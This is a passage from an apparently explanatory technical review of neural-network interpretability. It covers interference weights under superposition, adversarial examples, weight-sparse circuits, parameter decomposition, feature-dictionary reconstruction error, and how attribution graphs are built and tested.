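Overlapping features can still follow an exact interference-free law if they have a few well-separated values, few of them are active, and the network restores those values before the errors become too large. Restoration only partly works for graded features, such as how strongly a text is French. A threshold can return an inactive feature to exactly zero, but the network cannot correct an active value of 1.9 that should have been 2, because 1.9 is also a valid value.

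Errors in active values therefore carry over to the next layer. Suppose each layer copies a value and adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.16, the amount of interference that 50 active features caused in 2,000 dimensions. After ten layers, the total error has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If thresholds keep the inactive features at zero, a law that leaves out interference may correctly predict which features are active for many layers ahead, but their strengths for only a few.

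Researchers do not know whether trained networks with many layers restore feature values in this way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether these networks contain anything like a correction layer, and Hänni and colleagues regard one language model's resistance to small perturbations as only weak evidence that they do.

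## Interference weights in trained networks

Unless a network keeps removing interference, the overlaps between features also affect the rules that connect one layer's features to the next layer's. The simplest rules of this kind are virtual weights, the fixed dot products between earlier latents' decoder vectors and later latents' encoder vectors. For two whole dictionaries, they form the matrix

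V = U₂D₁

where D₁ is the decoder matrix of the earlier dictionary and U₂ is the encoder matrix of the later one. V contains no neuron weights, so it is an obvious candidate for a feature-level law.

Many entries of V are nonzero only because the space between the dictionaries has too few dimensions. Suppose 100 features pass through 20 dimensions, and each should affect only its own copy on the other side. The correct matrix has 1s on the diagonal, 0s everywhere else, and rank 100. But V is the product of a 100-by-20 matrix and a 20-by-100 matrix, so its rank is at most 20, and some entries that should be 0 cannot be. If every direction has length 1 and each feature's readout uses its own direction, V is the Gram matrix, and the bound on overlaps implies that the root-mean-square size of the off-diagonal entries is at least 0.2. Someone who knew all 100 features perfectly could therefore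 still find up to 9,900 spurious connections alongside the 100 real ones.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives two definitions of the spurious part. Under the first, interference is the difference between V and the ideal weights, which the network would have if the narrow space didn't prevent each pair of features from having its own weight. Under the second, a virtual weight counts as interference if setting it alone to zero lowers the network's loss or leaves it unchanged.

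The definitions can conflict. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained to compress and recover lists of words, "December" contributed to the readout of "Christmas". The ideal weights for that task connect each word only to itself, so this contribution is interference under the first definition. But it is real under the second definition if removing it makes the recovery worse.

The second definition is also an average over inputs. An example is the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, with an offset of −0.309 and exactly two features active at a time, each at 1. When features 1 and 2 are active, the virtual weight of 0.309 from feature 1 to its neighbour, feature 2, helps by cancelling the offset, which raises output 2 from 0.691 to the correct value of 1. When features 1 and 3 are active, the same weight produces a false output of 0.309 for feature 2. The weight reduces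 the squared error in the first case by as much as it increases it in the second, so if all pairs are equally common, it neither helps nor harms on average.

Olah, Turner and Conerly present their experiments as preliminary. In the first, they trained a network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2 percent of inputs. They stopped training early because the result then looked more like a real language model. They then trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted each virtual weight against its counterpart in the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still did not agree. Weights from latents to output tokens in the language models of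 Bricken and colleagues had shown a similar pattern.

In a language model, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters) had real and interference weights of similar sizes, so a size threshold could not separate them. To reproduce this, Olah, Turner and Conerly trained a network to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features through 16 dimensions, where A is a sparse random matrix. The real and interference weights then overlapped in size, although the researchers could not find a setting that kept all the behaviour they wanted after full training. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a learned ranking to decide which entries of a 128-by-128 matrix of this kind to keep. Keeping only the best-ranked entries gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so the interference weights harm performance, at least in this toy model.

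### A small transformer written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, latents and output scores. Because the model has no normalisation layers, each path is a fixed product of matrices. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original number of parameters. Together with a correction for the transcoder's error, these weights reproduce the transformer exactly.

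One of the words the model can complete is ACETYLCHOLINE, where it has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. If the virtual weights could change independently, making this one large would not have improved the model's predictions in training. The example is persuasive because both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly fitted dictionary can't explain the odd weight.

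Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. It is an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w from a source with value s to an output token j, it is

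effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where p_j is the model's probability for that token. Suppose w is 1 and the source has value 1 on one token in a hundred. If the model then gives token j a probability of 0.1, the effectiveness is 0.00045 nats (the nat is the unit in which they measure loss). If the probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is 900 times smaller. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other paths make its target very unlikely.

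A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when somebody removes it. For a weight to an output token, the change at each position is

ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, with the last term present only if j is the correct token.

The logarithm is negative when the weight is positive and the source is active. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the second term never offsets it, and the weight can only do harm. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking those weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

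Sometimes the largest weights are very helpful, as with a latent that responds to Chinese text, where they favour pieces of Chinese characters. For a latent that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights favour tokens in Arabic script. Ranking this latent's weights by effectiveness instead of size improves the list but leaves harmful weights among the helpful ones.

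A third latent activates on line breaks in code. Its activity depends on attention to code-like tokens, combined with negative weights that keep it inactive on other whitespace. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the latent through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant offset. Someone who looked only at the largest weights could therefore conclude that the latent tracks position, so understanding it requires adding up several weights.

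### How many weights a law could drop

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

For comparison, training lowered the loss by about 4.9 nats relative to guessing uniformly among the tokens, so removing 85 percent of the weights loses little of what the model learned. But the remaining 50 million weights are still about 17 times the original number of parameters. When only 1 percent of the weights remained, roughly as many as the original model has, performance became much worse.

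The results for helpfulness are similar. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness. This alone is weak evidence that the model needs half its virtual weights, because the values cluster around zero and random errors would also make many of them positive. Still, tens of percent remained when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero. About 2.4 percent of the weights accounted for 90 percent of the total positive helpfulness, but reaching 99 percent took 13.6 percent of them. These totals add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

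The most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, and within each group the most helpful weight has at least ten times the effect of the most harmful one. Below these, helpful and harmful weights mix, and effectiveness declines continuously over many orders of magnitude. There is no wide gap between large and small effects like the one that often lets physicists drop small terms, so the number of weights a description must include depends on how much error its user will accept.

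Apart from the transcoder's error, the expanded model is a law without neuron-level parameters, but it is far too long to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that this is mainly due to the choice of units, since the same computation can need many weights in one set of units and few in another. Suppose that each of 1,000 tokens that end a word makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin a word more likely by the same amount. Describing this token by token takes a million weights, while using one feature for each group takes 2,000 memberships and one weight. Their result is therefore evidence against a short law in terms of tokens and these latents, but better units might allow one.

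### Whether a description should leave them out

Olah, Turner and Conerly call interference weights essentially noise, because they do not improve the loss and would mostly disappear if the expanded network were trained directly. On this view, removing them reveals the circuits that training selected. They think alignment research, which studies whether a model's aims match those of its developers, can probably ignore these weights or at least give them much less attention. However, they are not fully convinced, and say that analysing a whole network through its features may depend on whether these weights can be ignored.

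But interference weights are also part of the computation. Closure concerns what the network will do next, whether or not that is useful, so a law that leaves out the weight from "IN" to "utions" is slightly wrong every time "IN" occurs. This error is negligible on ordinary text, but interference weights would matter much more if someone could choose an input that made many small effects add up.

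### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network get it wrong, usually too slightly for a person to notice. Superposition may explain why such small changes work. If feature directions don't overlap, an attacker who can change the feature values by a total length of ε can shift a feature's readout by at most ε. With 100 evenly spread directions in 20 dimensions, small changes to many overlapping features can shift it by √(100/20) × ε, or about 2.2ε, before the ReLU. These changes are unlikely to occur together in ordinary data, but an attacker can choose them.

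In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose with the number of features per dimension, but they hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability superposition explains in practice, because there were other good theories. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing either superposition or vulnerability affected the other. When they made features sparser in toy networks, superposition and vulnerability generally rose together, with a dip where features formed opposite pairs. When they trained networks on attacked inputs, a standard defence, the networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the networks they compared directly, average interference was about twice as high without this training.

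Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because they could not control its superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately at the same sparsity. A strong attack also raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but reconstruction error can change for other reasons. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bereska and colleagues in which a different estimate of the number of features sometimes rose as networks became more resistant.

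*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that training on attacked inputs makes a network drop features that small changes can easily disrupt. In a toy network with 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, this training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels. However, strong features reached a value of 6 and weak ones only 0.2, and the permitted attack was several times larger than any weak feature's value. Keeping the weak features would have been of little use whether or not they overlapped with others, so this experiment provides little evidence about interference itself.

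The most precise evidence comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). They trained small classifiers with fewer dimensions than classes and calculated the best attack from the overlaps between the class directions. Attacks found by a standard search pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical). Attacks designed for one network worked on another 5 percent of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 98 percent of the time when correlations across all the inputs gave the networks nearly identical overlap patterns. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

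Stevinson and colleagues correlated the predicted effects of attacks on image classifiers with the actual effects on the classes not directly involved in the attack. For a ten-class task, the correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had only two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. Overlap can thus cause vulnerability, and it largely determines the form of the attack when dimensions are very scarce. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that overlap is necessary for vulnerability, and the low correlation with ten dimensions suggests that other causes matter more when networks have more dimensions available.

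These experiments did not isolate interference weights between a language model's hidden features, but they are a good reason not to assume that a weight with little effect on ordinary text has little effect on all inputs. Turner and colleagues measured their pruned model's losses on text similar to the training data, so those losses do not show how well the pruned model would predict the original model's response to an attack.

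### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train networks with few nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss.

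One circuit determines whether a string ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections attached to its main components. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Both the complete network and comparable ordinary networks made these mistakes. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence for a circuit than a low loss on the task used to find it.

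Individual weights are also easier to explain in weight-sparse networks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports that an automated method found explanations that held up on new data for 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 percent in ordinary ones. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary model, and they still use some superposition on harder tasks.

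Small circuits can also misrepresent the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on a language model trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. However, Drori also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after sentences about men and "when" after sentences about women. In another case, the full model used attention to find a name, while the circuit attended equally to every word. Some nodes had different meanings in the circuit than in the full model.

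The clearest failure was on a task where the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people named in the text. Drori searched for circuits using only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second name. Many of the circuits learned this shortcut and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 percent of the time. Drori also set omitted nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The problem therefore lies in the search for circuits and does not show that sparse training fails.

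Drori's earlier project, *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), left the network unchanged and trained dictionaries whose latents could each depend on only a limited set of earlier ones. A learned mask set the virtual weights for all other connections to zero. In a six-layer model with 70 million parameters, many of the remaining connections made sense, but a typical latent still had about 100 of them in the version Drori examined. Many latents never activated, and errors accumulated across layers even without the mask. The method also took its attention patterns from the original network, so it did not explain how features determine them.

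### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that only a few are necessary on any given input. These components serve the same role as the features in a dictionary. The difficult step is establishing which components are unnecessary, because removing many parts at once can give the right answer by accident when their errors cancel. In a comment on Drori's post, a developer of parameter decomposition suggested that such cancellation may explain the misleading circuits, and recommended removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets instead.

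*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds this test into the training of the decomposition. An adversary searches for combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal most changes the network's behaviour, and training adjusts the decomposition until removing them preserves that behaviour. The researchers applied the method to a complete language model, including its attention layers, which have been hard to describe with dictionaries. *Exploration: Fine-Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a small case study, gives the model's size as 67 million parameters. It found that training only the component labelled as specific to German worked better than training a broader selection. This suggests that some components correspond to real structure, though one edit is weak evidence.

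A decomposition of this kind does not need a separate weight for every pair of features, but Turner and colleagues point out that its components are still connected through the residual stream. Multiplying one component by the next gives virtual weights again, with similar interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly also question whether a network's weights are always a sum of separate parts. If two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give a weight of 4.

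## What a feature dictionary leaves out

Virtual weights describe how latents affect one another, but the latents of a trained dictionary never reproduce the whole activation. With e for the reconstruction error, the activation is

h = Dz + c + e

and the next layer responds to all of it, including e. (For a transcoder, e is the part of the MLP's output that the latents miss.) If two activations with the same latents but different errors lead to different next latents, closure fails, even if every latent matches a real feature and no features interfere.

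The error is rarely small. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. It had the lowest error of the four designs they compared, but still left 27 percent of the variance in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. However, a large error is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, so its size alone doesn't show how badly closure fails.

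### Variance and behaviour

The fraction of variance unexplained is the average squared length of e, divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated components with variances of 99 and 1, and the next layer reads only the second. A dictionary that keeps only the first component discards everything the next layer reads, yet it leaves just 1 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 99 percent for a dictionary that keeps only the second.

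Trained networks contain milder versions of this mismatch. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no function after the first token of the text. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two. Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's activation vector into a small component, chosen for its estimated effect on the model's output, and a remainder. The small component accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Replacing it with another concept's small component put that other concept among the top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 5 percent.

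A more direct test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the network and measure how much the loss rises. Researchers often report the result as the share of loss recovered relative to removing the activation altogether, which can make serious damage look minor. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) replaced every MLP with transcoders in a model that predicts cell types. The loss rose from 2.48 to 4.63, compared with 12.67 with no MLPs, so the transcoders recovered 79 percent of the loss. But if the losses are in nats, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of more than eight.

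The loss can also miss failures of closure, because an error may change the next layer's latents without changing the prediction on ordinary text.

### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether the error has any structure. Using 329 publicly available sparse autoencoders for three language models, they fitted linear maps from activations to their errors. On new activations, the maps explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, averaged over coordinates. They explained less for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance explained.

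This does not restore closure, because the map needs h as its input and the latents alone do not provide it. But it is good evidence that dictionaries miss whole directions of the activation, not just scattered noise. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a few linear variables that are always active, which would capture more of the state but make the description less sparse. They also tried to predict the error at one layer from the reconstructions of the components just before it, and could explain only 6 to 10 percent of it. Most of what one dictionary loses therefore cannot be recovered, at least linearly, from those reconstructions.

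Wider dictionaries have smaller errors, but with diminishing returns. For layer 20 of a model with nine billion parameters, with about 60 latents active, the fitted curve is

fraction unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

This gives about 31 percent at 16,384 latents, 25 percent at 131,072 and 22 percent at a million. The total never falls below a constant 18.6 percent at any width, and halving the part above that constant takes a dictionary roughly nine times as wide. The constant is extrapolated beyond the widths tested and applies to one layer and one level of sparsity. Shi and colleagues caution against treating it as a limit on every method.

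Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

e = unlearned features + dense structure + error introduced by the dictionary

A feature dictionary's reconstruction error can have three parts. The first is unlearned features, which are too rare for a dictionary of that width to include. The second is dense structure, which is any part of the activation h that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as random noise. The third is error the dictionary introduces when the direction or value it gives a learned feature is slightly wrong. If this third part is not a linear function of h, a linear map from h can recover only the first two, and what the map misses is an estimate of the third.

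The measurements partly support splitting the error this way. In the middle layers, widening the dictionary at a fixed sparsity reduced the predictable part of the error and left the remainder about constant, as expected if wider dictionaries mainly add missing features. New dictionaries also fitted the predictable part only modestly better than the remainder, leaving 54 percent of its variance unexplained, against 59 percent for the remainder. A slower and more accurate way of choosing latents lowered the total error by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the remainder, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of the remainder.

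Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations, which they made by adding known amounts of noise to a dictionary's own reconstructions. The method's estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. But it failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so the three-way split is still a hypothesis about real activations. Both the predictable part and the remainder raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is safe to ignore.

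In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that dictionary errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size, and he called these errors pathological. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that the difference disappeared when the baseline instead moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. A likely reason is that random directions mostly point where real activations rarely vary, and the network is less sensitive there. Compared with the new baseline, dictionary errors look about as harmful as ordinary changes of the same size. This is only mildly reassuring, because the network distinguishes inputs through ordinary changes in the activation.

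### Attribution graphs and error nodes

The most developed attempt to trace computation through latents puts the error into the diagram explicitly. Ameisen and colleagues start from a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents also write to later layers:

z_l = JumpReLU(U_l h_l)

ŷ_l = D_{1→l} z_1 + D_{2→l} z_2 + … + D_{l→l} z_l

Here h_l is the residual stream at layer l, ŷ_l is the reconstructed MLP output, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The reconstructed output at layer 10 can thus depend on latents from layers 1 to 10.

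Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents, of which about 88 were active on each token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the model got wrong or found easy.)

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a particular prompt more exactly. They run the original network on the prompt and copy the reconstruction error at every layer and position, the attention patterns, and the numbers the network divides its activations by to normalise them. With these held fixed, the local model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly.

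The local model matches the network's output on the prompt by construction, because it adds the transcoder's error back as a constant. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 4, the model adds 1. If the transcoder had output 0, the model would add 5 and match just as exactly. Agreement on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the latents determine what the network does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point and diverges from the true function elsewhere.

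An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation times the virtual weight between them, including any route through the frozen attention heads. Since everything between latents is linear, the edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backwards stops at them. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware in which the spelling and capitals were scrambled. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

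### Replacement and completeness

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without meeting an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes with more weight on the influential ones.

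Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from a latent and 20 percent from an error node, and the latent gets 75 percent from tokens and 25 percent from another error node. The replacement score is the product of the two non-error shares, 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, while completeness is an average of them and lies between 0.75 and 0.80. The replacement score therefore falls as paths get longer, even if each step is equally complete.

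Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for single-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. The completeness scores are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length seems to account for most of the difference. The average path has 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in the single-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of its average path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores.

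Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match how the network computes its answer. For a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in, the single-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the collapsed version hides a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. If the original network works that way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful than the single-layer graph, despite its better replacement score.

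The scores also cannot be converted into unexplained variance. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, gives figures for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The table lists these figures beside those for three of the dictionaries that Zhuo and colleagues compared on the same 100 prompts.

| Dictionary | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
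|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | about 11.5% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 360 active latents, shared between layers as needed | 27.1% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 360 active latents, 10 in every layer | 27.6% | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 452 active latents | 32.2% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| *CLT-Forge* | 20–30% | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The three projects used different models and prompts, so comparisons between them are unreliable. But even within the Qwen3-8B results, the dictionary with the most unexplained variance has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which provide more paths that avoid error nodes. In the extreme case, a graph that uses all the original neurons has a replacement score of 1, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, so the score means little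 unless the number of active units is also given.

A replacement score does not predict the damage from removing the errors, because it ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If two error nodes contribute +5 and −5 to a latent that gets +1 from other latents, they have 10/11 of the influence on it, but removing both leaves the latent's input unchanged. If both contribute +5, their share is the same, but removing them lowers the input from 11 to 1.

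Removing the error nodes, which hold the part of the network's state that the latents don't explain, is therefore a separate experiment. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues (2025) did this for circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits and limited how well they could perform, while removing those in the outputs of attention layers and MLPs did less harm. This is plausible, since an error in the residual stream can include information from every earlier layer, whereas an MLP's error covers only what that MLP added.

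### Attention in terms of features

The local model also copies the network's attention patterns and holds them fixed, without explaining how they arise. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation.

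Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include that reason. Before a head compares positions, it gives each pair of positions a score,

score = h_qᵀ W h_k

where h_q is the activation at the position that is looking, h_k is the activation at the position it might attend to, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. Replacing each h with its latents, constant and error turns the score into a sum over pairs. With 100 active latents at each position there are 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms, most of them small. For "Aunt Sally", the large terms came from heads that look for any name and, more specifically, for the name of an aunt or uncle.

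Each pair of latents has a fixed weight for each head, so this part of the law needs no neurons. But it is very long, because the number of pairs is the square of the number of latents. The errors also reappear in every term that pairs e with a latent, the constant or another error. Finally, how much a head attends to one position depends on the scores at all positions, and Kamath and colleagues do not yet have an automatic way to identify why a head did not attend to the other positions.

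### Errors across several layers

Most reconstruction errors in the literature come from dictionaries that read the original network's activations. If a dictionary replaces the MLP in every layer, later dictionaries read activations that earlier ones have already distorted. Let δ be the difference between the altered and the original activations. To a first approximation,

δ at the next layer = Jδ + e

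where J describes how the layer transforms a small change in its input. Suppose each of 16 layers adds an error of length 0.1. If the errors are perpendicular and the layers neither shrink nor stretch them, the final difference is 0.4. If all the errors point the same way, it is 1.6, and if each layer also stretches the difference by 10 percent, it is about 3.6. The new errors may grow as well, because the dictionaries never saw distorted activations in training.

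*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* distinguishes three tests that show what a feature dictionary leaves out when it replaces an MLP. The first replaces a single MLP. The second replaces all of them but gives each dictionary the original activations. The third also replaces all of them but lets the errors propagate. A replacement that reproduced every MLP exactly would do equally well on all three. Only the third tests whether the dictionaries' latents can predict many layers ahead without help from the original network.

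*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaced just one MLP in a 160-million-parameter model with a transcoder, and the loss rose to that of an earlier version trained on only a quarter of the data. The researchers worked on one MLP because they expected that rewriting all of them would make the model unusable. Replacing all the MLPs has led to results such as the 50 percent agreement in the 18-layer model and the rise from 2.48 to 4.63 in the cell-type model. Both of these tests kept the original attention layers, so they overstate how much of the network the latents can replace.

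Better dictionaries should reduce the problem, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of latents lowered the unexplained variance by about 11 percent. If that rate continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many latents. The error also varies by layer. With the same number of active latents in every layer, the dictionary left more than 40 percent of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19 of 36, but under 4 percent in the last layer. A prediction that starts from early latents must therefore pass through the layers the dictionary describes worst.

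Kamath and colleagues tried to include attention by replacing attention layers with something like a transcoder, and by using sparse autoencoders on those layers' outputs. In both cases, errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs. The researchers settled on a separate sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at every layer. This stops the build-up, but only because each layer's latents are computed from the original network's activations instead of from earlier latents. It also gives up the fixed weights of transcoders, so links that pass through MLPs may hold only for the prompt being studied.

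## Predicting the effect of changing a feature

A feature-level law can predict every activation in a large sample of text and still be wrong about what one feature does. Suppose a "Paris" latent and a "French city" latent are always both on (1) or both off (0) in the sample, and a latent in the next layer always has the same value. One law could say that the next latent copies "Paris", another that it copies "French city", and a third that it averages the two. All three laws have zero closure error on the sample. But if an experimenter switches "Paris" off and leaves "French city" on, they predict 0, 1 and ½ for the next latent.

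Editing features by hand can settle such disagreements, but the edited activation may be one that no text produces. Models can sometimes detect such edits. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) altered eight language models' activations at one sentence, either by dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero, or by adding random noise. They then asked each model which sentence they had altered. All eight could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. These edits are cruder than changing a single feature, but they show that a model's response to an edit can depend on the artificial disturbance itself.

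### Which edits causal closure covers

A coarse description is causally closed if it shows every past distinction that matters for its future. This condition applies to states that actually occur. In a deterministic network, everything after a given layer depends only on that layer's activation across all positions, so the result is the same whether a prompt produced the activation or an experimenter inserted it. Causal closure therefore covers any edit that replaces one naturally occurring activation with another.

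Most experiments change a few latents and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which can take the network outside this range. In an interchange intervention, as Geiger and colleagues point out, every inserted value comes from a run on a real input. But the inserted value and the rest of the activation may never occur together, as with "French city" on and "Paris" off. Other edits use values that never occur. For example, a latent computed with a ReLU is never negative, yet experimenters often multiply its value by −1 to suppress it.

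So a wrong prediction about an unnatural edit does not refute causal closure. The most general definition of causal abstraction that Geiger and colleagues discuss can include interventions outside the natural range, so it can be stricter than causal closure.

### Perturbation tests of attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how latents affect one another on a single prompt, in a local model that copies the network's attention patterns and reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues tested such graphs by editing latents in the original network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would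 suggest 92. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but it did not reliably predict the new digit.

Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the edit, so only fixed linear maps connect one latent directly to another. If latent A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A is almost certain to lower B. Checking whether C and the output then change as the graph predicts is more informative.

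To measure this more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, removed each latent in the graph in turn, and recorded the change in the latents downstream. They compared these changes with the graph's estimates of influence, which include indirect paths. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The comparison ignores signs, so it tests which latents an edit affects most, but not whether the edit raises or lowers them.

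A more demanding test is to make the same change in the local model and in the original network and compare the resulting changes in the activations. One layer later, their cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. A prediction of the right size that points 37 degrees away from the true change would give these figures, since the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

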